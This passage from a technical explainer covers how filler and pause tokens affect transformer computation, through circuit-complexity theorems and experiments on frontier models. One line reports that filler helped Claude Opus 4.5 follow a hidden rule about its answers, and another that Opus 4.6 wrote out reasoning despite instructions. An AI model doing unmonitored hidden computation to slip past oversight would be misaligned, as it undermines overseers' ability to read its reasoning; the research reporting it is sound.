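The 3SUM experiment covers only one problem, so it doesn't establish how far the benefits of filler extend. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, gives a more general answer. Theorists translate transformers into circuits, whose limits they have studied for decades, to work out which problems a transformer can solve with filler and which with a chain of thought.

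### Circuits and four classes of problems

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns a string of input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

To check whether a string of 1,000 bits contains two 1s in a row, a circuit can use 999 AND gates, one for each neighbouring pair, and one OR gate that combines their results. This circuit has 1,000 gates and a depth of 2. For a million bits, the same design takes a million gates, but its depth is still 2.

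Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the classes below, size can grow at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | Depth for inputs of length n | Building blocks | Example problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, NOT gates | Does the string contain two 1s in a row? |
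| TC0 | constant | the same, plus majority gates | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | AND and OR gates with two inputs, NOT gates | Do n shuffles return five cards to their original order? |
| P | any polynomial | any algorithm that runs in polynomial time | Do a set of facts and "if A and B, then C" rules contradict each other? |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With some constant inputs added, it can test whether the number of 1s reaches any chosen threshold. These gates can compute parity, the second problem in the table. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, four gates test whether there are at least one, two, three or four 1s, and they output 1, 1, 1 and 0. A last gate combines these outputs with alternating signs, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no AC0 family can compute parity.

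Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. A circuit can therefore combine shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and reduce 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds. Doubling the number of shuffles adds one round, so the depth grows with log n. Theorists believe that no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can combine n shuffles, even with majority gates, but they haven't proved it.

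The rule puzzles can require long chains of deductions. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists them, under the name "Horn-clause satisfiability", among the P-complete problems. Every problem in P can be translated into any of these, so they are the problems in P least likely to have a fast parallel solution.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it, but AC0 and TC0 are the only neighbouring classes that theorists have proved to be different. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that even whether TC0 equals P is an open question.

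### Why filler stays inside TC0

To show that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, theorists build a circuit that does the same computation. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual method: make a small circuit for each operation in a layer, join them, and stack the layers. Attention is the hardest part because it averages numbers from many positions. Majority gates can do this in constant depth if the numbers have logarithmic precision, meaning their length in bits grows in proportion to log n. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has constant depth.

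The circuit's size is polynomial in the number of positions, N. Suppose it needs at most N^c gates for some fixed c, and that n^k filler tokens follow a question of n tokens. Then:

- N = n + n^k, which is at most 2n^k
- the number of gates is at most N^c, and so at most 2^c × n^(kc)

The second line is a polynomial of a polynomial, so it is still a polynomial in n. With c = 3, a question of 100 tokens gives a circuit of up to a million gates. Adding 100² = 10,000 dots raises that limit to about a trillion gates but makes the circuit no deeper. The precision also stays logarithmic in n, because the logarithm of 2n^k is about k times the logarithm of n.

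This argument would fail with exponentially many filler tokens. A circuit could then have one AND gate for every input whose answer is yes, and an OR gate to combine their outputs. Such a circuit is two or three gates deep and can solve any yes-or-no problem, but for a 100-bit input it could need up to 2^100 gates, or about 10^30. Filler therefore stays inside TC0 because the depth is fixed and the amount of filler is limited.

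### Turning a circuit into filler

The upper bound doesn't show that filler helps. Pfau and colleagues left open whether transformers with filler can solve every problem in TC0, or even in AC0. In 2025, two papers proved that they can, using different methods.

London and Kanade start from a circuit and build a transformer that imitates it. They assign one pause token to each gate and one to each wire, and put the wiring plan into the position vectors. Two transformer layers then do the work of one layer of gates:

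1. Each wire token copies the value of the gate or input where the wire begins.
2. Each gate token attends to its wires and adds up their values, and the feed-forward part converts the sum into a 0 or a 1.

A circuit of depth 5 takes 10 transformer layers this way, however many gates it has. But the number of pause tokens can be large. The parity circuit for 100 bits has 100 threshold gates with 100 wires each, and a final gate with another 100 wires. With 10,100 wires and 101 gates in total, this method uses 10,201 pause tokens.

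This construction covers all of TC0 if the transformer's numbers have logarithmic precision, but only AC0 if they have constant precision, meaning a fixed number of bits for every input length.

London and Kanade prove that pause tokens *strictly* increase what constant-precision transformers can compute. Their proof compares circuit sizes. Without pause tokens, the transformer corresponds to a circuit with at most n^k gates for some fixed k. But for every k, some problems in AC0 need more than n^k gates. The transformer can't solve those problems unless it has enough pause tokens.

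That proof allows an unrelated network for each input length. Someone could then build the right answer for each length into the network, including answers that no algorithm can compute. Theorists usually rule this out by requiring one simple procedure to generate the whole family of networks, a condition called uniformity. London and Kanade's result is weaker under that condition. It compares transformers of the same fixed depth, and the number of pause tokens grows as 2 to the power of (log n)^c, which is faster than any polynomial when c is above 1. For 1,024 input tokens and c = 2, that is again 2^100.

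London and Kanade could not prove that pause tokens add anything at logarithmic precision. To do so, they would have to find a TC0 problem that a transformer without pause tokens is too small to solve. The best known lower bounds for TC0 circuits show only that some problems need slightly more than n wires for an input of length n, while attention between all pairs of tokens already accounts for about n².

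### Filler as storage for a formula

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, uses logic to prove its result about TC0. A 1990 theorem shows that TC0 is exactly the set of problems that can be written as formulas about positions in a text, using "there is", "for all" and "for most pairs". For example, "some letter appears twice" becomes "there is a position i and there is a position j such that i comes before j and both hold the same letter".

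This formula has two variables, so a text of n letters gives n² ways to choose i and j. The construction assigns one padding token to each choice. For the text "abca", that means 16 tokens, and the network evaluates the formula from the inside out:

1. Each token works out its own i and j and looks up the two letters. Only the token for i = 1 and j = 4 finds a match with i before j.
2. For "there is a j", each token attends to the tokens with the same i and averages their results, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The average is 1/4 for i = 1 and 0 for the others. Anything above 1/8 counts as true.
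3. For "there is an i", each token averages over the tokens with the same j. The average is again 1/4, so the statement is true.

"For most pairs" works the same way, with a threshold of one half. In general, a formula with k variables takes n^k padding tokens for a text of n tokens, and the number of layers depends on how deeply the formula nests its parts. A longer text requires more padding but no more layers. With five variables, a text of 100 tokens needs 100⁵ padding tokens, or ten billion.

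Merrill and Sabharwal then add looping. With polynomial padding and about (log n)^d repeats of a block of layers, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, which extends TC0 by letting circuit depth grow in proportion to (log n)^d. For 1,024 tokens, the block repeats on the order of 10 times when d = 1 and 100 times when d = 2. Ten rounds of combining shuffles in pairs are enough to reduce 1,024 shuffles to one.

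### What the 2026 results change

The two 2025 papers made different assumptions about the transformer. London and Kanade used ordinary softmax attention and let the vectors grow longer with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised attention that spreads its weight evenly over only the highest-scoring positions. Such assumptions can considerably change results about transformers without padding, so it was unclear how much the padding theorems depended on them.

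*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, May 2026) proved that most of these choices make no difference. Both types of attention lead to the same classes, and so do short and long vectors, provided that each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others. This condition is easy to meet. Distinguishing a million positions takes 20 bits per position, and a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits.

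In a padded transformer, only precision and depth still affect what the model can compute. Constant precision gives AC0 and growing precision gives TC0, and looping raises both classes in step with the number of repeats. Making the vectors polynomially longer doesn't let a padded transformer of fixed depth compute anything more, so the depth limit doesn't come from a shortage of space at each position.

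Svete and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that transformers of reasonable size can't solve everything in AC0 or TC0 without padding. They also note that existing constructions don't establish the minimum padding a given problem needs. Their proofs use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits on each side of the point, and they warn that the results may not carry over to the floating-point numbers common in practice.

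### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought can take a transformer of fixed depth well beyond TC0, if the usual beliefs about these classes are right. How far depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal work out what different numbers of steps allow:

- About log n steps add little or nothing. For an input of 1,000 tokens this is about ten steps, and they found no concrete reasoning problem where so few would help. At logarithmic precision such a model stays inside TC0, according to the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.
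- About n steps are enough to follow n shuffles, because the model can write down the order of the cards after each one. More generally, it can imitate any machine with a fixed number of states.
- About n² steps are enough to find out whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links.
- Polynomially many steps give exactly P.

The proof for P shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer generates one token for each step of the machine, and each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer uses attention to add up the earlier moves, which gives the machine's current position on the tape. It then uses attention to find the machine's last visit to that position and retrieve the symbol it wrote there.

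Li and colleagues prove a similar result with circuits. With T steps, a transformer with constant precision can compute anything that a circuit of about T gates can, however deep the circuit. They also trained transformers on tasks including composing permutations (the general form of the shuffle problem), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. The networks succeeded with only a few layers when they used a chain of thought, but needed many layers or failed altogether without one.

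This power doesn't depend on the intermediate results being words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that Saunshi and colleagues have shown that looped transformers can reproduce any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of iterations. Both methods lengthen the chain of dependent steps, which takes more time. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large model "likely intractable in practice".

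### Which limits have a proof

To conclude from the layer limit that an 80-layer model can't solve a problem, we also have to know that no method solves it in 80 steps or fewer. That claim covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and for most interesting problems it depends on a conjecture.

| Claim about transformers of fixed depth, with polynomially many filler tokens | Status |
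|---|---|
| Filler doesn't increase the number of layers | Follows from the architecture |
| At constant precision, filler can't make parity solvable for all lengths | Proved, since parity is outside AC0 |
| At constant precision, some deeper transformer can always solve more | Proved |
| At logarithmic precision, filler can't make the shuffle problem solvable for all lengths | True if TC0 differs from NC1 |
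| At logarithmic precision, filler can't make the rule puzzles solvable for all lengths | True if TC0 differs from P |
| At logarithmic precision, some problems require filler | Open |

The third row comes closest to a general proof that width can't replace depth. London and Kanade show that for any number of layers, some deeper transformer can solve problems that transformers with that many layers can't, even when both can use any polynomial amount of filler. They rely on a 1986 theorem by Håstad, who found problems that AC0 circuits of one depth can solve but polynomial-size circuits one level shallower can't.

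The rows about shuffles and rule puzzles rest on a different kind of argument. TC0 can translate every problem in NC1 into a shuffle problem. If a transformer with filler could solve the shuffle problem for every length, it could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. The same argument applies to the rule puzzles, with P in place of NC1.

The comparison between filler and chain of thought also depends on precision. At constant precision, chain of thought is provably stronger because it can compute parity and filler can't. At logarithmic precision, it is stronger only if TC0 differs from P. London and Kanade call pause tokens "strictly less expressive" than chain of thought, but they acknowledge in their discussion that this is widely believed but not proved.

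If TC0 equaled P, an 80-layer model would still have 80 layers, but every problem with an efficient algorithm would have a shallow solution, including problems that look serial. Filler could then in principle do whatever a polynomially long chain of thought can. Hardly anyone expects TC0 to equal P, but the possibility shows that the limit on depth doesn't by itself prove that filler can't solve a particular problem.

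### What this tells us about a single model

All of these theorems except the layer limit concern inputs of unbounded length. A real model has a maximum input length, and none of the theorems gives a length at which a particular model must fail. Even if TC0 differs from NC1, combining 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes only ten rounds, which might fit within 80 layers.

It is also unclear whether constant or logarithmic precision better describes a real model. A model might use 16-bit numbers whatever the length of the text, which can be described as constant precision. Since 16 is also the base-2 logarithm of 65,536, logarithmic precision describes the model equally well for texts of up to 65,536 tokens. A padded transformer can compute parity with logarithmic precision but not with constant precision, and we can't tell from a single model which description applies.

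The positive theorems make other favorable assumptions. They set no practical limit on the number of padding tokens, and the theorist chooses the weights. In London and Kanade's construction, even the position vectors encode the circuit's wiring. This fixes each pause token's role before the network receives the question, whereas a language model would have to learn those roles.

London and Kanade tested how hard this is by training two-layer transformers to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits. With only the final answer as a training signal, the networks never did better than chance, with or without pause tokens. They then added hints by training the networks to output at the first pause token whether the input had at least one 1, at the second whether it had at least two, and so on, as in the first layer of the parity circuit. With these hints, networks with pause tokens did better than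 those without, which had fallen to chance by 100 bits.

Without pause tokens, only the last position could attend to the whole input, which was part of the problem. When London and Kanade let every position attend to every other, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, but pause tokens still did better. The ordinary network also had different hints, which may explain some of the gap. Its early positions couldn't count all the 1s, so it learned the parity of the bits so far. Li and colleagues report that a single layer learned parity in their experiments, so failure at 100 bits doesn't show that a shallow network can't do the task.

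## What filler does in large language models

Most language models tested with filler in 2023 gained nothing from it. Lanham and colleagues saw no improvement in a commercial model, and Sachan saw none in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. GPT-4's accuracy did rise by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, but it did not clearly improve on three other maths tasks.

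Many newer models score higher with filler tokens, some by more than ten points. The gain may not come from extra width, because the tokens might also change how a model processes the prompt or what it learns in training.

### Training with pause tokens

Goyal and colleagues found that adding 10 or 50 periods to an ordinary model's prompts made no difference. Pause tokens did help when the model had seen them in training. The researchers tested models of 1 billion and 130 million parameters on nine tasks. With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the larger model beat an ordinary one on eight tasks and the smaller model on six. With pauses in fine-tuning only, the larger model gained less, improving on about five tasks and scoring lower on GSM8K.

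The largest gain was 18 percentage points, by the larger model on SQuAD, a reading test in which the model has to find the phrase in a passage that answers a question. On the maths word problems in GSM8K, the same model went from 7.5% to 8.5% with ten pauses, but back to 7.5% with 50. We would expect this difference if pauses add only width, because a model can compare many parts of a passage with the question at once, while a word problem usually takes several steps in order. But a model that gets more than 90% of GSM8K wrong may know too little maths for any extra computation to help much.

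Goyal and colleagues tested whether the pauses helped only by improving the model during training. They pretrained a model with pauses, then left them out of fine-tuning and testing. Clear gains remained on only two tasks, so most of the benefit seems to require pauses when the model answers.

Researchers still disagree about why pause tokens have an effect in fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier research: extra computation, more weight on hard tokens during training, and an anchoring effect at sentence boundaries. It proposes a fourth, that pause tokens change the context in which the model learns to predict nearby tokens. Only the first explanation involves width.

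### Filler and repeats on maths problems

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that many recent models benefit from filler without any such training. He created two sets of problems and made the models answer immediately.

The first set has 3,000 randomly generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each, although some experiments used only 600 of them. One example is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down to a whole number. Five of its six operations form a chain:

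1. −35 × 23 = −805
2. −805 // 30 = −27
3. −27 × −68 = 1,836
4. −65 − 1,836 = −1,901
5. 133 − −1,901 = 2,034

Only the sixth operation, 77 − (−56) = 133, can happen alongside the others. Each operation may take a model several layers, but the chain of the other five could still fit into a network with dozens of layers. The depth limit therefore doesn't rule out an immediate answer. A multiplication or division consists of smaller operations on digits, and some of those can run in parallel.

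The second set has 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle schools, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school competitions. One is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105). Greenblatt avoided better-known competition problems because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of them immediately. Its success on them did not depend on their difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

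Besides asking for an immediate answer, the prompt told the model that a count from 1 to N would follow the problem "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". In a second version, Greenblatt printed the problem several times in place of the count. Here is how Opus 4.5 did with different amounts of filler:

| Filler after the problem | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
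| None | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Count from 1 to 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| Count from 1 to 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Count from 1 to 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Count from 1 to 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| Count from 1 to 3,000 | 50.2% | not reported |

The gain from 45.2% to 51.0% is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷), since Greenblatt compared the two conditions on the same problems.

On arithmetic, counting to 30 gave Opus 4.5 9.7 of the 11.9 points it gained by counting to 100, and counting past 100 lowered the score again. This levelling-off fits the view that filler adds width, because once there are enough positions for the parts of a problem that can run in parallel, more positions wouldn't help. But it doesn't rule out that filler adds steps in sequence. If each number in the count allowed one more step, a problem with seven operations would also stop benefiting well before the count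 reached 100.

With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Counting to 300 instead closed only about 13% of the gap between its score without filler and that score. We would expect roughly this from the depth limit, although written reasoning has other advantages, such as the chance to notice and correct a mistake.

### Which models benefit

Greenblatt ran a shorter comparison on more models, with a count to 100 or ten copies of the problem for arithmetic, and a count to 300 or five copies for competition problems. These are some of the results, in percent:

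| Model | Arithmetic: immediate | Arithmetic: filler | Arithmetic: repeats | Competition: immediate | Competition: filler | Competition: repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
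| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

Of the 17 models that Greenblatt tested with filler on arithmetic, five improved, eleven showed no detectable change, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got much worse. On competition problems, eight improved and none got significantly worse. GPT-4 didn't benefit on either set, despite its earlier gain on GSM8K.

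A row of filler numbers after each arithmetic problem lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, even though repeating the problems raised it to 68.3% and filler helped the model on competition problems. The model can evidently use extra positions, so something about the numbers must have interfered with the arithmetic. The model may have confused them with the numbers in the problem, but nobody has tested this.

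Repeats tended to help more than filler, especially in weaker models. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points from repeats on arithmetic and nothing measurable from filler. Repeats also give the model a second reading of the problem, so this difference doesn't tell us much about width. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, which Greenblatt could test only with repeats.

Greenblatt also estimated how much harder a problem the models can solve with repeats. He asked Opus 4.5 how long each competition problem would take a strong high-school student, then found the student time at which a model gets half of the problems right. For models that benefit at all, repeats increase this time by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of about 1.3, which would take a model from three-minute problems to four-minute ones. Filler gives about the same increase in the strongest models. The times are Opus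 4.5's guesses rather than measurements of real students, though Greenblatt considers the method reasonable.

### More tasks and kinds of filler

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues published tests of 13 frontier models on four-digit multiplication, arithmetic of the kind Greenblatt had used, and counting the variables in a short piece of code. Most of the models could already do the counting task almost perfectly, so the main comparison covers the other two tasks, with 1,000 problems each. The filler was a count from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens long.

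| Model | Multiplication: without and with filler | Arithmetic: without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% → 81.8% | 45.8% → 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% → 65.8% | 31.5% → 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% → 97.0% | 51.0% → 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% → 77.9% | 34.5% → 32.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% → 82.7% | 13.6% → 14.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% → 35.8% | 12.4% → 12.6% |
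| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% → 95.1% | 23.4% → 22.8% |
| GLM-5 | 42.2% → 39.2% | 11.9% → 13.4% |

Filler improved the performance of DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 on multiplication but not on arithmetic. This fits fairly well with the idea that filler adds width. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 single-digit products, which a model can compute independently before adding them up, while most operations in the arithmetic problems depend on earlier ones. A simpler explanation is that filler helps only when a model already has some ability at a task, as Baherwani and colleagues suspect. These four models got most of the arithmetic problems wrong, while Opus 4.5, which did better at arithmetic to begin with, improved on both tasks.

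Baherwani and colleagues report gains of up to 13 points. That figure excludes an apparent 30-point gain by Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, which is unreliable. Some models write out their reasoning despite being told not to, mostly on harder problems. The experimenters discard these answers, which leaves mostly easier problems and makes the model look better than it is. They could stop Opus 4.5 from writing out its reasoning by starting its answer for it, but Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this, and it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies.

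The same problem affects the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic without filler, so filler could barely have raised its score anyway.

The choice of filler can matter a lot. On multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, fruits, American states and random characters. With about 100 filler tokens and ten solved examples in the prompt, 12 kinds helped and 5 hurt, with an average gain of 0.8 points. Without examples, the kinds that had helped most tended to hurt. All 17 kinds provide about the same number of positions, so that number alone can't explain the differences. The differences are still consistent with filler adding width, because each column starts from its token's embedding, and some embeddings may be easier for a model to use than others.

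Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 73.62% of 10,000 multiplication problems with filler and 73.19% without, a difference no larger than chance would produce. They also fine-tuned the model on filler generated by Opus 4.5, and it learned to print the same sequences but got no benefit from them. Fine-tuning gave the model filler to copy, and reinforcement learning gave it feedback on whether its answers were right, but neither showed it what to compute at the filler positions. Pfau and colleagues' training on dots alone had much the same limitation.

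Filler also helped Opus 4.5 follow a simple hidden rule about its answers without losing accuracy on the multiplication itself.

### Could the filler be just a cue?

In Greenblatt's quick tests on competition problems, Opus 4.5's improvement seemed to come from the filler itself rather than the prompt's description of it. A commenter on his post had suggested that mentioning "extra space to process the problem" might simply lead the model to treat the question as one where accuracy matters. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with the original wording, 51.1% when Greenblatt called the numbers "distractor tokens", and 50.4% when he removed the explanation. When he kept the explanation but left out the filler, it scored 45.8%, close to its no-filler baseline of 45.2%.

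So the gain depends on the tokens and hardly at all on what the prompt says about them. But a long row of numbers could act as a cue by itself. We can test that by moving the row before the question, where the model still sees it but can't use it to work on the problem.

Baherwani and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 with the word "pause" repeated many times, either before or after the question. After the question, the filler raised accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Before the question, the changes were +1.6 and −1.6, about the size of the measurement error. Filler therefore seems to help Opus 4.5 only when the model can use the filler positions to process the question. The test isn't perfect, because moving the filler also changes the text directly before the answer.

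Qwen3-235B gave a different result. Baherwani and colleagues left the filler after the question but blocked its attention to everything before it, so the columns at the filler could hold nothing about the question. Without solved examples in the prompt, the model got 57.3% of multiplication problems right with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler, and 60.7% with blocked filler. In this case the benefit can't have come from computation on the problem at the filler. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention, or that the change in position helped.

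Filler can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to reasoning. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication after ten examples, but close to 0% when the filler was a list of animals. The list made it stop using the short answer format and write very long replies.

Another comparison by Baherwani and colleagues bears more directly on serial depth. If generating filler one token at a time gave a model extra sequential steps, it should do clearly better with filler it generates than with the same filler in the prompt. Opus 4.5 scored 82.0% on multiplication with generated filler and 80.7% with filler in the prompt. On arithmetic, it scored 53.5% and 52.5%. These differences are about as large as the measurement error, so there is no sign of an extra benefit from generating the tokens.

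### What the models compute at the dots

The studies so far mostly compare scores. To see what happens at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They first checked that filler helps these models on four tasks:

- Adding a number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to about 72%.
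- Adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. DeepSeek V3 rose from 21.1% to 24.1% and Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%.
- Naming a letter in a word the model has to look up first, such as the last letter of a state's capital. DeepSeek V3 rose from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%.
- Solving a small system of equations. DeepSeek V3 rose from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2 rose from 18.4% to 36.4% on an easier version.

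These gains seem to conflict with Greenblatt's results, in which DeepSeek V3 did not improve significantly on arithmetic (16.7% without filler and 18.0% with it). The most likely explanation is that filler helps on some tasks but not others. Greenblatt did find a small gain for the same model on competition problems, from 28.2% to 30.4%, and the later DeepSeek V3.2 improved on multiplication but not on nested arithmetic.

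The position of the question may explain why filler helps more on the equations than on nested arithmetic. A simplified equation problem gives bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21 and some irrelevant variables, then asks for 2cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and 129 in order, so the task isn't especially parallel. But the question comes at the end, and until then the text doesn't show which variable is needed. As in Pfau and colleagues' 2SUM-Transform experiment, filler adds positions that can attend to both the question and the earlier values. In nested arithmetic, the model can start on the innermost brackets before it reaches the end. DeepSeek V3 also got over 80% of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems wrong without filler, so they may have been too hard for it.

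Brauer and colleagues then measured the models' attention. Without filler, the attention from DeepSeek V3's answer position to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. Most of the rest goes to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, attention to the question at that layer drops to 3–4%, while 13% goes to the filler if there are 10 dots and 18% if there are 100. The dots in turn attend to the question and to earlier dots. Much of the information therefore seems to reach the answer through the filler, which takes it through more token positions without adding serial depth.

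Brauer and colleagues could often read the intermediate results with the logit lens, which Bharadwaj had used on a much smaller network. When DeepSeek V3 correctly adds two atomic numbers with ten dots as filler, the first number shows up most clearly at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. Without filler, both numbers are harder to read, and they don't appear at separate positions. The model seems to use the extra positions to handle the two facts in parallel.

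In wrong answers, the two numbers are usually still there but their sum is missing, which means the model found the facts but failed to add them. The same happens without filler, so we can't infer from this pattern what filler contributes.

Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that doesn't require knowing the right intermediate results in advance. It collects the 50 most prominent tokens from the filler positions and gives them to another language model, which guesses what the first model was computing. Across the four tasks, its top two guesses included the true intermediate results in 82% to 94% of cases. The guesses depend on what the filler holds. For addition of two facts in DeepSeek V3, replacing the true numbers in the token list with random ones cut the success rate from 82.3% to 39.2%. But all four tasks have intermediate results that a single word or number can name, and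 Brauer and colleagues make no claims beyond such tasks.

A result that someone can read in the activations may still have no effect on the answer. Transplanting keys and values tests whether it does. In one experiment, Brauer and colleagues used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activations at 100 dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. It reached first place in only 13% of cases, perhaps because the model could still read the second question directly.

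For the task with two facts, they copied smaller parts of the filler. A row of 50 dots took up 53 positions, and the first atomic number was readable at 12 of them. Copying those 12 from a question with a different first element raised the source question's answer by 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole row. Copying the other 41 raised it by only 12. The result was similar for the second number, which had 16 positions, some of which may overlap with the first 12.

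This is the clearest evidence of width in a large model, because different groups of dots carry different parts of the problem and the answer depends on both. However, the model could have looked up the facts at the end of the question, rather than at the dots, and then copied them over, in which case the filler would serve partly as storage.

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with a chain of thought on the equations. When DeepSeek V3 writes out its reasoning, each value appears in the activations just before the position where the model writes it down. With 25 dots, the values appear across the filler, with later steps of the calculation in higher layers. When the model answers immediately, the values appear in the same layer order, but all at the answer position. Brauer and colleagues stress that this is a visual comparison on a single task. It illustrates the depth limit well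 but hardly tests it, because the architecture forces later steps into higher layers anyway.

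## When extra width can replace missing depth

Filler adds no layers, but a reply to Long's post pointed out that it may still help a model get further along a chain of dependent steps. A model might be unable to complete some step within three layers at one position, but able to do so by spreading the work over a row of dots. That leaves more layers for later steps. The reply added that this stops working once even the shallowest way of solving the problem needs more steps than the model has layers.

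### Faster steps

Suppose each step in a chain is a multiplication with 16 products of single digits and a final addition. One position can compute four products per layer and needs one more layer to add all 16, so the step takes five layers. If two positions split the products, each computes eight in two layers, and the whole step takes three.

| Positions per step | Layers for the products | Layers per step | Steps that fit into 80 layers |
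|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

Each step needs its own two dots. A dot can't read positions to its right, so the left-hand dot of a pair can't use the other's products in the next multiplication. The next two dots can read both sets of products, add them up and do the next multiplication. At two positions per step, 26 steps take 52 positions.

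The numbers are invented, but every step has some minimum number of layers. Here it is two, because the addition can't start before the products exist. Down to that minimum, adding filler looks just like adding depth. Someone who tested this model only on problems with 20 multiplications would see it fail without filler and succeed with it.

### Preparing for every outcome

A model can also start on a step before it knows the previous result, by working out the step for each possible result. Take the earlier example in which a model identifies Obama's wife at layer 60 but stores her date of birth in layer 30. If the model had looked up a different candidate's date of birth at each of ten dots in layer 30, it would only have to pick the right one after layer 60.

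Another reply to Long suggests that models already do this with ordinary text. When a model is asked which country the second city in a list belongs to, it has probably already looked up the country of every city while reading the list. The reply predicts that models would do much worse if they had to order capitals by country size and name the 23rd without writing out the list, even though that chain of steps isn't long either.

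The cost of this method grows quickly. With ten possible results at each step, the model has to follow this many branches:

| Steps prepared in advance | Branches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 |

If each dot handles one branch, six steps would need a million dots, and ten steps would need 10 billion. Preparing for every outcome can therefore save a few steps but can't replace a long chain of them.

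The branches multiply like this only if they stay separate. Under the rule x → x² + 1 (mod 97), every branch leads to one of the same 97 remainders, so the model has at most 97 cases to handle at each step. Some problems of this kind can be solved in far fewer rounds than the chain has steps.

### Chains with a parallel shortcut

Nine boxes each contain a slip of paper that names another box. Starting from A, the slips lead to F, C, H, B, G, D, I and E. One person who opens the boxes in that order needs eight steps to reach E.

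Now put a person at every box. In each round, everyone looks at the box their own slip names, reads the slip there, and copies it over their own. After one round every slip names the box two hops ahead, after two rounds the box four hops ahead, and after three rounds the box eight hops ahead. Computer scientists call this pointer doubling. To find where A's chain ends, only the people at four of the boxes need to update their slips:

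| Box | Slip at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | C | B | E |
| C | H | B | D | not needed |
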